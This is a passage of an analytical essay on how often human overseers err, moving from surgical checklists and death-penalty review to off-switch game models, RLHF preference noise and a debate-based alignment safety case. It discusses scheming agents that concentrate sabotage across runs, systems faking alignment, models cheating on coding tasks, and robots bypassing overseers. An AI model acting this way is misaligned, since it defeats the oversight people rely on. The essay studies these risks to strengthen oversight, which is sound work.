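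This is encouraging for oversight, because the clinics saved their second readers for the highest-risk cases and lost nothing by it. However, the AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from directing their attention to the right women. Unlike a tumor, an AI agent trying to sabotage a company could also disguise a command so that it gets a low risk score.

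### Checklists in surgery

With a checklist, people don't have to remember every step under pressure. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's 19-item list for surgical teams. A 2009 study found that after hospitals introduced the list, complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where from July 2010 the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the change at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither drop was statistically significant.

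The checklists in Ontario may still have prevented some deaths. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 60 lives in three months. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to 20 percent in the odds of dying, but not with anything close to the halving that the 2009 study reported. The checklist also didn't seem to help more when patients were in greater danger. Deaths after emergency operations fell from 4.51 to 4.12 percent, which is about the same proportional drop as for deaths overall, and this change wasn't statistically significant either.

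Surgical teams in Ontario may often have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Nearly all large community hospitals said they used the checklist for at least 99 percent of operations, but Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted such claims, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully for only 39 percent of operations. In several of the other studies that found large benefits, surgical teams also received training in working together. In Longwoods, Canadian supporters of the checklist objected to the Ontario study's methods.

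The 2009 study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit, because hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which could have made staff more careful in other ways. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, but Ontario's figures are probably the better guide to what happens when an authority orders everyone to use one.

Tetlock and Mellers warn that holding people accountable for following a procedure can turn it into a ritual. Ontario's public reports counted completed checklists, which gave hospitals a reason to complete them but not necessarily to use them well. If a company counts its reviewer's completed checklists, the reviewer may likewise tick the boxes without doing the checks.

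### Years of review for death sentences

American courts take more care over death sentences than over almost any other decision. Nearly all death sentences follow a jury trial, and higher courts review every one, usually several times. By contrast, about 95 percent of felony convictions come from plea bargains, and courts rarely review them.

Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate how many death sentences were wrong (*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*). Courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that led to exoneration. But most people on death row eventually leave it, usually because a court reduces their sentence to life in prison, and the search for evidence of their innocence then largely stops.

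To allow for this, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. They estimated that if everyone had remained under threat of execution, courts would have exonerated 4.1 percent within about 21 years, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent people never prove it. The estimate implies that at least 300 of the 7,482 were innocent.

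Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2006 that American criminal convictions had an error rate of 0.027 percent. The figure came from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions. A company would make the same mistake if it divided the disasters it had traced to its reviewers by all the changes they approved.

The 4.1 percent figure doesn't show whether the extra care in capital trials makes them more accurate than other trials, because nobody has a comparable estimate for other crimes. Capital cases may also be harder to decide, since the authorities are more willing to pursue a case with weak evidence when someone has died.

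But the data do show that high stakes make courts better at finding their mistakes afterwards. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who still did. Gross and colleagues think the prisoners who left death row were, if anything, more likely to be innocent, since judges who have doubts often reduce the sentence. If so, the threat of execution increases the chance of discovering a mistake by more than a factor of eight.

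This extra effort probably prevents many wrongful executions. If 4.1 percent of the 1,320 people executed between 1977 and the time of the study had been innocent, that would be more than 50 people. Gross and colleagues believe the true number is lower, but they are almost certain that several were innocent.

### Choosing what to add

Accountability works mainly by motivating people, while the other measures can help even people who are already trying their best. The measures also differ greatly in how long they delay a decision.

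| Measure | What it mainly adds | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | Motivation | The person takes somewhat longer |
| Second reader | Independence, if the readers make different mistakes | One more reading, plus follow-up of extra false alarms |
| Specialist | Skill | However long it takes for one to become available |
| AI support | Information and a guide to where attention is needed | May save time |
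| Checklist | Information | A short pause |
| Repeated legal review | New evidence and independence, with motivation from the threat of execution | About 10 years on average from conviction to exoneration |

For a company with an AI coding agent, the most useful second opinion would come from someone who works differently from the first reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 8 percent of dangerous commands. If they read the same code in the same way and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both will miss 4.3 percent. If the second reviewer instead runs each command on a copy of the database and checks what it deletes, r might fall to 0.1, and both would miss only 1.4 percent. Some AI researchers hope that debate between AI systems could likewise give a judge information that the judge would not have found alone.

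Even a fall from 8 to 1.4 percent is less than sixfold, but losing the database costs 10,000 times as much as a bad spelling fix. To meet the break-even condition, the company would probably have to reduce the stakes too. For example, it could keep deleted records for 30 days so engineers can restore them. That would delay permanent deletion without delaying the agent's other work.

But someone still has to notice the mistake within the 30 days. Reducing a death sentence to life in prison also leaves time to correct a wrongful conviction, yet most of the people looking for the mistake then stop. A company that makes deletions reversible should assign someone to check them before the 30 days run out.

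## Alignment models in which costly human mistakes are rare

Besides adding a second reader or keeping deleted records for a month, a company can try to build an AI system that asks a person before it does something harmful. AI researchers have worked out mathematically when such a system would have reason to ask, and the answer depends on how often the person is wrong. Several of the best-known models describe the person with logit choice, the formula in which the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the loss it would cause grows. The person in these models therefore almost never makes a disastrous mistake.

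### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act immediately, which leaves the person no chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure how good or bad the action would be.

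If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. When the action is good, she allows it, and the result is the same as if the robot had acted immediately. When the action is bad, she switches the robot off, and the result is the same as if it had switched itself off. A robot that is certain about the action neither gains nor loses by waiting. If it has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad, waiting is the best option.

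This works only because her decision gives the robot information. If lightning sometimes triggered the off switch, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off that way, and would do better to protect the switch or switch itself off.

People aren't always right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To allow for mistakes, they used logit choice, which they describe as a person who occasionally errs in "unimportant" situations. They also assumed that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

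σ² × R − |μ| × C

where R measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's true value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is less sure and the person is more discerning. The car should not wait for the toddler, because it is nearly certain that it should drive to school and the child's decision would have little to do with whether something was wrong.

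Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is more likely to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot uncertain about everything.

### People who make mistakes at any stakes

Wängberg and colleagues called the logit assumption unrealistic. They let the person be wrong with any probability, and let that probability differ between good actions and harmful ones. The average result of deferring to her is then

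p × (1 − e₁) × G − (1 − p) × e₂ × B

where p is the chance that the action is good, G is the gain if it is, and B is the loss if it is harmful. She blocks good actions with probability e₁ and approves harmful ones with probability e₂.

Suppose an AI coding agent is considering a change that has a 90 percent chance of saving the company $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of costing it $100,000. The agent can't tell which will happen, but the reviewer might be able to.

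| What the agent does | Good change goes ahead | Harmful change goes ahead | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 100% | 100% | −9.1 |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Defers to a reviewer who is never wrong | 100% | 0% | +0.9 |
| Defers to a logit reviewer with noise of 1 | 73% | Almost 0% | +0.66 |
| Defers to a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time | 80% | 20% | −1.28 |

The logit reviewer is wrong about 24 percent of the time, more often than the reviewer in the last row, but nearly all her mistakes are refusals of good changes, which lose only 1 each. The reviewer in the last row is wrong 20 percent of the time whatever the stakes, so she approves one harmful change in five. Deferring to her is much better than acting without asking, but worse than doing nothing. Deferring to a reviewer who is equally likely to be wrong about good and harmful changes is worthwhile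 only if her error rate is below about 8 percent.

Real people probably fall between these two, but closer to the second. If the measured trends continued, a hundredfold rise in the stakes would cut the error rate by only about a third, both among baseball umpires and in Dean and Neligh's experiment with red and blue balls. A reviewer who rejects 20 percent of the good changes would then approve 13 percent of the harmful ones, and the average result of deferring to her would be −0.60.

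A reviewer who approves nearly everything is far worse. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands planted among their requests. If the reviewer lets through the same share of bad changes and approves 97 percent of the good ones, deferring to her gives an average result of −7.8, little better than not asking her.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added an earlier step in which the person tells the robot about some of her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates how much she would like a new recipe. It then cooks the recipe, does nothing or lets her decide. They proved that if she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer to her only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Deferring must also give a better average result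 than the robot's other options.

They also ran 1,000 simulations with several ways of estimating her preferences. A robot that kept only its best guess never deferred, because it did not track its uncertainty. If asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who is always right.

Benavoli and colleagues criticize Wängberg and colleagues for representing a mistaken person as someone who deliberately chooses what is worst for her. That is an odd way to describe a mistake, but the arithmetic above depends only on how often she is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues' own main model adds random noise from a bell curve to the value of each option, so mistakes become rare even faster as the stakes rise than they do under logit choice. In another version, she can't distinguish options whose values are close but is never wrong about larger differences, so disastrous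 mistakes are impossible.

Later models extend the game in other ways. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers many decisions in a row, and its agent has reason to ask because of the rewards it has learned to expect rather than uncertainty about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction that the robot can block, and again includes random noise in the person's decisions.

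*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers both people who follow logit choice and people who err at a constant rate. Its robot takes human mistakes into account, so it has reason to ask for confirmation. If the reviewer who is wrong 20 percent of the time has to approve each change twice and her mistakes are independent, she will approve only 4 percent of the harmful changes, and the average result rises from −1.28 to +0.18. But if the correlation between her two answers is 0.5, the result is −0.55, still worse than doing nothing. Asking again catches accidental approvals, but it does little good if she thinks the live records are test copies.

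### Learning from human comparisons

Logit choice is also part of the standard method for teaching AI systems what people want. Developers show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula for linking scores to choices, called the Bradley-Terry model. This is the logit formula with the noise set to 1 and the gap between the two scores in place of the loss from the mistake. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

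According to the formula, people almost never choose the worse answer when the gap is large. The reward model uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from people's choices. If 73 percent of people prefer one answer, the estimated gap is 1, and if 99 percent do, it is 4.6.

An error floor disrupts this inference. Suppose people choose the worse answer at least 5 percent of the time, however bad it is, because they misread it or click the wrong button. They will then choose the better answer at most 95 percent of the time, so the formula will never give a gap larger than about 2.9 from a direct comparison. An answer with a clumsy ending and one with a fatal dose of medicine could both appear to be 2.9 worse than a good answer. A language model trained on those scores would gain by accepting a 10 percent chance of giving the fatal dose in return for an improvement of 0.3 elsewhere.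 Comparisons with other answers can help, since the fatal dose should also lose to the clumsy ending, but only if someone makes them.

The 5 percent error floor in Christiano and colleagues' model reduces this problem. Training penalizes a reward model for each human choice it fails to predict. Under the plain formula, one wrong click on a pair with a gap of 10 brings a penalty of 10, so a few slips can push the reward model toward smaller gaps. The floor cuts that penalty to about 3. But it also keeps the reward model from learning much about the size of large gaps, because gaps of 10 and 100 both predict 95 percent agreement. People's choices can still show that the fatal dose is worse, but they reveal little about how much worse.

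*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of careless raters that predict very different rates of serious mistakes. In one, a rater who isn't paying attention chooses at random, so some errors remain however large the gap between the options. In the other, carelessness makes every gap seem smaller to her. If gaps seem half their real size, she is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time when the gap is 10, and less often when it is larger. A developer could find out which model fits better by including some comparisons with obvious answers and counting the mistakes.

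Researchers have found several other ways the formula fits people badly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Different people also want different things, and choices between two answers at a time can't reveal how many kinds of people there are or what each kind wants.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people don't fit the formula, the scores also depend on which answers the developers compared. When dangerous answers are rare, nearly all the comparisons may be between ordinary ones, and developers will then mostly be fitting the scores to people's opinions about those.

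A misfit also slows learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that with randomly chosen pairs, any departure from the formula makes the number of comparisons needed grow roughly with the square of the number of items, much faster than when the formula holds exactly. With 500 items, a departure of about 0.002 percentage points is enough to have this effect, and the paper estimates a departure of about 8 points at a typical level of agreement among raters.

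These results mostly concern disagreement and inconsistency, so they don't show how often people are wrong about large differences. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses systematic error more directly. Its model of human behavior allows people to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and it predicted people's actions better than logit choice did. If logit choice can't explain people's behavior even when their goals are known, researchers can't reliably use it to infer those goals from behavior alone.

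Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback should vary with the person and the situation, and change over time. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using an assistant on a phone, and anyone may tire during a session. They praise B-Pref, a test that simulates raters who make systematic mistakes, but note that it doesn't use data from real people or research on cognitive biases.

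### Agents that ask for help

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but a deployed agent might make millions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of decisions, any of which could cause a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. At each step, the agent can act or ask a human mentor what she would do. It never observes how risky its actions were, so it can learn only from her answers. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as she would while asking her less and less often.

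Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. There can be so many kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them, and if advice about one kind reveals nothing about the others, the agent has to guess what to do in the rest.

They then proved that the agent can succeed under two main conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a family of rules simple enough to learn from examples, and an action she recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent predicts what she would do and follows that prediction if she has already recommended the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise, it asks her. As the number of decisions grows, the share it asks about approaches zero, and so does its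 extra risk of catastrophe compared with hers.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to agents that also have to do useful work. Suppose one of two doors leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out risks permanent failure. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, and conditions similar to those in the earlier proof hold, its average performance approaches the mentor's.

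The method is not ready for practical use, as the paper acknowledges. It relies on the agent recognizing unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing system can do. The rate of questions also falls very slowly. If each situation is described by ten numbers, the guarantee allows roughly 530,000 questions in the first million decisions, leaving aside constant factors. An agent that started with a set of past examples could probably ask far fewer.

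Neither proof uses logit choice. The mentor can be wrong, and she doesn't have to be more careful when more is at stake. But the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as she does, so the guarantee offers little protection if she is unsafe. Suppose she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision. Over 10,000 decisions, she has a 37 percent chance of avoiding one. Over 100,000 decisions, her chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that is almost as safe as she is will almost certainly cause a catastrophe too.

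Plaut and colleagues recognize this problem. They think high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is "almost always safe", and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI there. A 2019 result by Kosoy, which they discuss in the later paper, makes the stronger assumption that the mentor never takes an unsafe action. She doesn't always take the best action, however, and the agent can eventually do better than she does.

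The proofs also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule, so she gives the same answer to the same question however tired she is. Any false belief she holds becomes part of that rule. If she thinks live records are test copies, the agent will learn from her to delete them and similar records, and will stop asking about them.

The agent's questions will be hard, because it asks about the situations least like any it has asked about before. These may also be unfamiliar to the mentor, so an excellent record on routine questions doesn't show that she will answer the hard ones correctly.

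### Which conclusions survive an error floor

Researchers who use these models know that they are simplifications. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game that represents many complicated situations. They say they consider only one very simple kind of human error. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that simple models of people make learning feasible and that more realistic ones would make it harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds the theoretical defense that logit choice follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means that the model assumes as little as possible about people beyond how good their choices are on average.

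The Bradley-Terry model is also a defensible simplification in everyday use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls it a "local approximation" that is useful because it makes training simple, not because it captures every reason that preferences vary. An approximation that works for choosing the more helpful of two ordinary answers can still be badly wrong when the gap between answers is very large. As long as people are right more than half the time, enough comparisons will show which of two answers is better, so an error floor does little harm when developers only need to rank answers.

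The central idea of the off-switch game also still holds. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to consult them, even if they sometimes make mistakes. In the earlier example, deferring was better than acting without asking unless the reviewer was wrong more than 92 percent of the time. The reviewer had to be more accurate for deferring to be better than doing nothing.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make it safer to rely on a person. Suppose a robot is considering an action with a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 10. The table shows the average results with these amounts and with amounts 100 times larger.

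| What the robot does | Gain of 1 or loss of 10 | Gain of 100 or loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.89 | 89 |
| Defers to a logit person with noise of 1 | 0.72 | 99 |
| Defers to a person with the same noise and a 5% error floor | 0.70 | 94 |
| Defers to a person who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.77 | 77 |

When the stakes are small, the robot does best by acting without asking. When they are large, a robot that expects logit choice defers, because it expects the person to be right almost always. It also defers if it expects her error rate to fall to 5 percent but no further. But if it expects her to be wrong 20 percent of the time whatever the stakes, it always acts without asking, because multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change which option is best. In this example, the robot never defers to someone whose error rate stays above about 9 percent.

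If the robot's estimates are right, bypassing her gives the better result on average. But suppose the chance of harm is really 5 percent, not the 1 percent the robot estimated. With the larger payoffs, acting without asking then gives an average of 45, while deferring to her gives 66, even though she is wrong 20 percent of the time. An overconfident robot would therefore bypass her even when deferring would give the better result on average.

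Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that tries to work out what they really want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. But they also examined robots that are wrong about what people care about or how rational people are, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

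If people's choices follow the logit model, designers could hope that a robot would choose to ask before its most dangerous actions. But if people's error rates stay high however much is at stake, a robot that concludes it shouldn't ask could be right or overconfident, and the designers might be unable to tell which. They would have to require the robot to ask before such actions, whatever it calculates, and make sure that the person it asks is good enough to be worth consulting.

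## AI debate and the problem of high-stakes settings

An overseer's error rate matters less if engineers can correct her mistakes before the damage adds up. In 2021 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the experiment with video clips, used this idea to split the alignment problem in two. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions cannot do great damage, so only an AI system's average behavior matters. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can cause a catastrophe, so the system also has to behave well in the worst cases.

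*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* builds on this division. In a safety case, a developer lays out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for AI systems whose work people can no longer judge unaided. Their argument covers only low-stakes settings, but they suggest ways to extend it, one of which depends on people making fewer mistakes about the errors that would do the most harm.

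### When retraining can keep up

A setting is low-stakes if the greatest loss from any single decision (ρ) multiplied by the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it (k) is small compared with the total value at stake.

Suppose the company's AI coding agent can only fix spelling, a bad fix costs at most $100, and the company retrains the agent after every 1,000 changes. The agent can then do at most $100,000 of damage before retraining, which a company worth $50 million would survive. If the agent can also delete a database worth $1 million, the maximum damage rises to $1 billion. Retraining after every ten changes would reduce it to $10 million. But even retraining after every change would not reduce it below $1 million, because one bad decision is enough to lose the database.

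If the judges who train the system never make mistakes, its total shortfall compared with a perfectly aligned system grows roughly as ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions produce only about ten times the shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision falls as T grows.

But judges do make mistakes. To account for a trained system that still errs in a share ε of cases, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρεT, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ε at 1 percent, it adds at most $1 per decision when ρ is $100 and at most $10,000 when ρ is $1 million, for as long as the agent works. Retraining more often doesn't shrink this term, because the same judges supply the training signal.

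### How debate could help a judge

Debate is a way to improve that signal. Suppose an AI system, Alice, says a 3,000-line change is safe. The reviewer can't read it all, so a second system, Bob, looks for flaws. Bob says the change deletes a folder of live customer records, and Alice replies that the folder contains only test copies. They narrow the dispute until one question would settle it, such as whether last week's invoices are in that folder. The reviewer checks and decides who is right, and the winner receives the training reward. If both systems argue well enough, honesty should be the best strategy, because the opponent can expose a lie.

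The reviewer sees only one branch of the argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best, even though it shows only one of the many ways the game could have gone.

A debate can mislead even a careful judge if Alice makes an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw but would take more computing power to check than either system has. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on newer rules, in which Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. They are optimistic that these rules defeat obfuscated arguments, but only for questions where small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer.

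The experimental evidence is mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't. So far, it hasn't made judges more accurate when they knew nearly as much as the debaters.

### Four claims, two of which fail

The safety case concerns an AI agent that does research for its developer in a data center with no outside connection. The developer sends a question, lets the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, receives something like a research paper and then resets the data center. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The developer would have to defend four claims to show that the agent won't do this.

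| Claim | Main support | In a high-stakes setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to debate about as well as they can | Evidence that they aren't avoiding winning arguments | Still needed |
| Systems that debate well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases | Proofs about the debate rules and tests of human judges | Still needed |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | Fails |
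| The agent can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate | Limits on what the agent can do | Fails |

None of these is secure yet, even when the stakes are low. A system might deliberately avoid some winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to rule this out. They also expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts to secure. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but their systematic mistakes will not.

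The claim about unacceptable harm depends on how many bad actions a disaster requires. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being bad. If one bad action is enough to sabotage the research, the chance of sabotage is 63 percent. If it takes five, the chance is 0.4 percent.

But an agent that wanted to do harm would concentrate its bad actions rather than scatter them at random. Over 100 runs it could take 100 bad actions without exceeding a rate of 0.1 percent, and by putting five in each of 20 runs it could sabotage 20 papers. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose having a separate model debate each finished paper several times, and using the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate catches occasional slips, but not a false belief that leads the judge to the same wrong verdict each time.

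In high-stakes settings, a single action can cause a disaster, so the claim about unacceptable harm is false by definition. The claim about a stable error rate also loses its support, because continued training corrects a system only after it has made a mistake. An AI system that pretended to be aligned during training might need only one opportunity afterwards to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings.

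Even the isolated data center may be higher-stakes than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the safety case, warn that AI-generated research could convince developers that a dangerous new model is safe. Resetting the data center would remove the agent, but developers who had already accepted the false conclusion would still believe it.

### Errors that shrink too slowly

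One of Buhl and colleagues' two ideas for high-stakes settings is to hold debates about actions before the system takes them, and to generate many candidates so that it can discard the doubtful ones. They think this might keep the error rate low, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem that a single error can cause serious harm.

Their other idea is that the evidence for a low error rate might also show that the remaining errors are harmless. They consider it plausible that "human error is anticorrelated with the severity of error," so that judges would miss only minor mistakes. They are "far from confident" in these ideas but think them worth pursuing.

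The low-stakes safety case doesn't need this hope because it allows for a scheming agent by assuming that every error has the worst possible result. At high stakes, every error would be a disaster under that assumption, so a safety case needs something like this hope instead.

Even if judges made fewer mistakes when the stakes were higher, that wouldn't be enough to keep harm low. Suppose they miss 10 percent of the errors that would cost $100, 5 percent of those that would cost $10,000, and 1 percent of those that would cost $1 million. The average loss per error still rises from $10 to $500 to $10,000. To hold it at $10, they could miss only one in 100,000 of the million-dollar errors. Harm could stay low if the AI system made very few grave errors, but that would depend on the system and not on the people judging it.

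In terms of the break-even condition, the exponent a has to be above 1 for expected harm to fall as the stakes rise. The Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues gives some idea of how far people are from this. They multiplied the bonus by 100, so

a = ln(error rate at low pay / error rate at high pay) / ln(100)

On the Cognitive Reflection Test, errors fell from 62 to 52 percent, so *a* is about 0.04. The table gives the results for all five tasks scored as right or wrong. It includes the highest *a* compatible with the data and how much expected harm would have grown if the harm from each error had risen in proportion to the bonus.

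| Task | a, best estimate | a, highest plausible | Growth in expected harm, best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.04 | 0.07 | 84-fold |
| Base rates, in percentages | −0.01 | 0.01 | 103-fold |
| Base rates, in head counts | 0.02 | 0.06 | 90-fold |
| Card rule, numbers and colors | −0.01 | 0.01 | 106-fold |
| Card rule, drinking age | 0.02 | 0.09 | 93-fold |

Even the most favorable figure, 0.09 on the drinking-age problem, would mean 66 times as much expected harm. The estimates for baseball umpires and for Dean and Neligh's volunteers are also about 0.09.

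Pay is only a proxy for severity. The larger bonus gave the Nairobi students more reason to try without changing the questions. The experiment shows that extra effort helps little, but it didn't test whether people spot serious errors more easily than trivial ones.

AI debate may not benefit from any extra effort people make when the stakes are high. Training requires far more verdicts than people could give, so the safety case relies on an AI model that imitates human judges. If that model learns from verdicts people gave in practice debates, where no disaster could follow, its training data will not reflect any extra care they would take in a real emergency.

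### Whether grave errors are easier to see

The hope therefore depends mostly on grave errors being easy to notice, and some are. If a paper reported that a simple trick had made a dangerous model completely safe, other researchers would be surprised and would probably try to repeat the result. They would be less likely to check a paper that exaggerated a small improvement.

Debate could also make hidden flaws easier to see, since Bob has an incentive to look for them. But the safety case suggests questions such as whether a paper contains any untrue claims. Bob can win that debate by pointing out a wrong date, and he gains nothing extra for finding faked data. Unless the developers reward Bob more for serious flaws, debate will draw the judge's attention to whichever flaw is easiest to prove.

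Other grave errors look trivial. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming in a model and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it may behave well only because it knows it is being tested, which could make the test worthless. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

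Research can be misleading as a whole even when no single piece of it contains an error. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI models work, and are wrong only when that assumption is wrong, the chance is 10 percent. A judge could check every paper, find nothing wrong and still badly overestimate how safe the model is. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing debate methods can't handle this problem, because the methods assume that the answers to smaller questions are easy to combine.

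Researchers could measure whether judges miss fewer grave errors than trivial ones, but they have paid little attention to such questions. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments matter at every stage of alignment training, yet the cognitive and social properties of those judgments "remain strikingly under-examined."

### How training selects the errors that judges miss

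Training would make any measurement of how many grave errors judges miss out of date. A system trained on human approval learns to avoid the errors that people catch. Bowkis and colleagues argue that its remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Ninety are obvious, and judges catch 95 percent of them. The other ten are subtle, and judges catch only 10 percent of those. If each round of training eliminates the errors that judges catch, the system improves quickly at first, but the judges become much less useful because most of the remaining errors are subtle.

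| Rounds of training | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share of these errors that judges catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87% |
| 1 | 13.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 12% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10% |

The judges in this example are as skilled at the end as at the start, but they catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because nearly all the obvious ones are gone. A developer who found before training that the judges caught 87 percent of errors would greatly overestimate how well they could check the finished system.

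This selection helps if grave errors are usually obvious, because training will then remove most of them, but it doesn't help with subtle ones. If one of the ten subtle errors would be catastrophic, it has a 73 percent chance of surviving three rounds of training. A scheming system would be worse, since it would look for harmful actions that the judges can't recognize, so its most harmful actions would be the hardest to see.

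AI systems already produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. People can still catch many errors like this fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as developers give AI systems work that is harder to check.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

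A judge may also miss an error because she trusts the system that made it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two experiments with hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time." It answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

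In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with an older OpenAI chatbot and could change their answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but the chatbot alone scored 75 percent. When the chatbot was wrong, only 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right answer.

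The two-sided arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help when the chatbot was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Many of the people who resisted the chatbot's wrong answers had caught it contradicting itself, a clue that a more consistent or more deceptive system wouldn't provide.

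Half of the participants also knew about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about the effect of stakes, because the bonus depended on the chatbot's improvement rather than directly on participants' answers. Participants would earn it only if the same chatbot became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions by imitating how they had questioned it, and nobody did.

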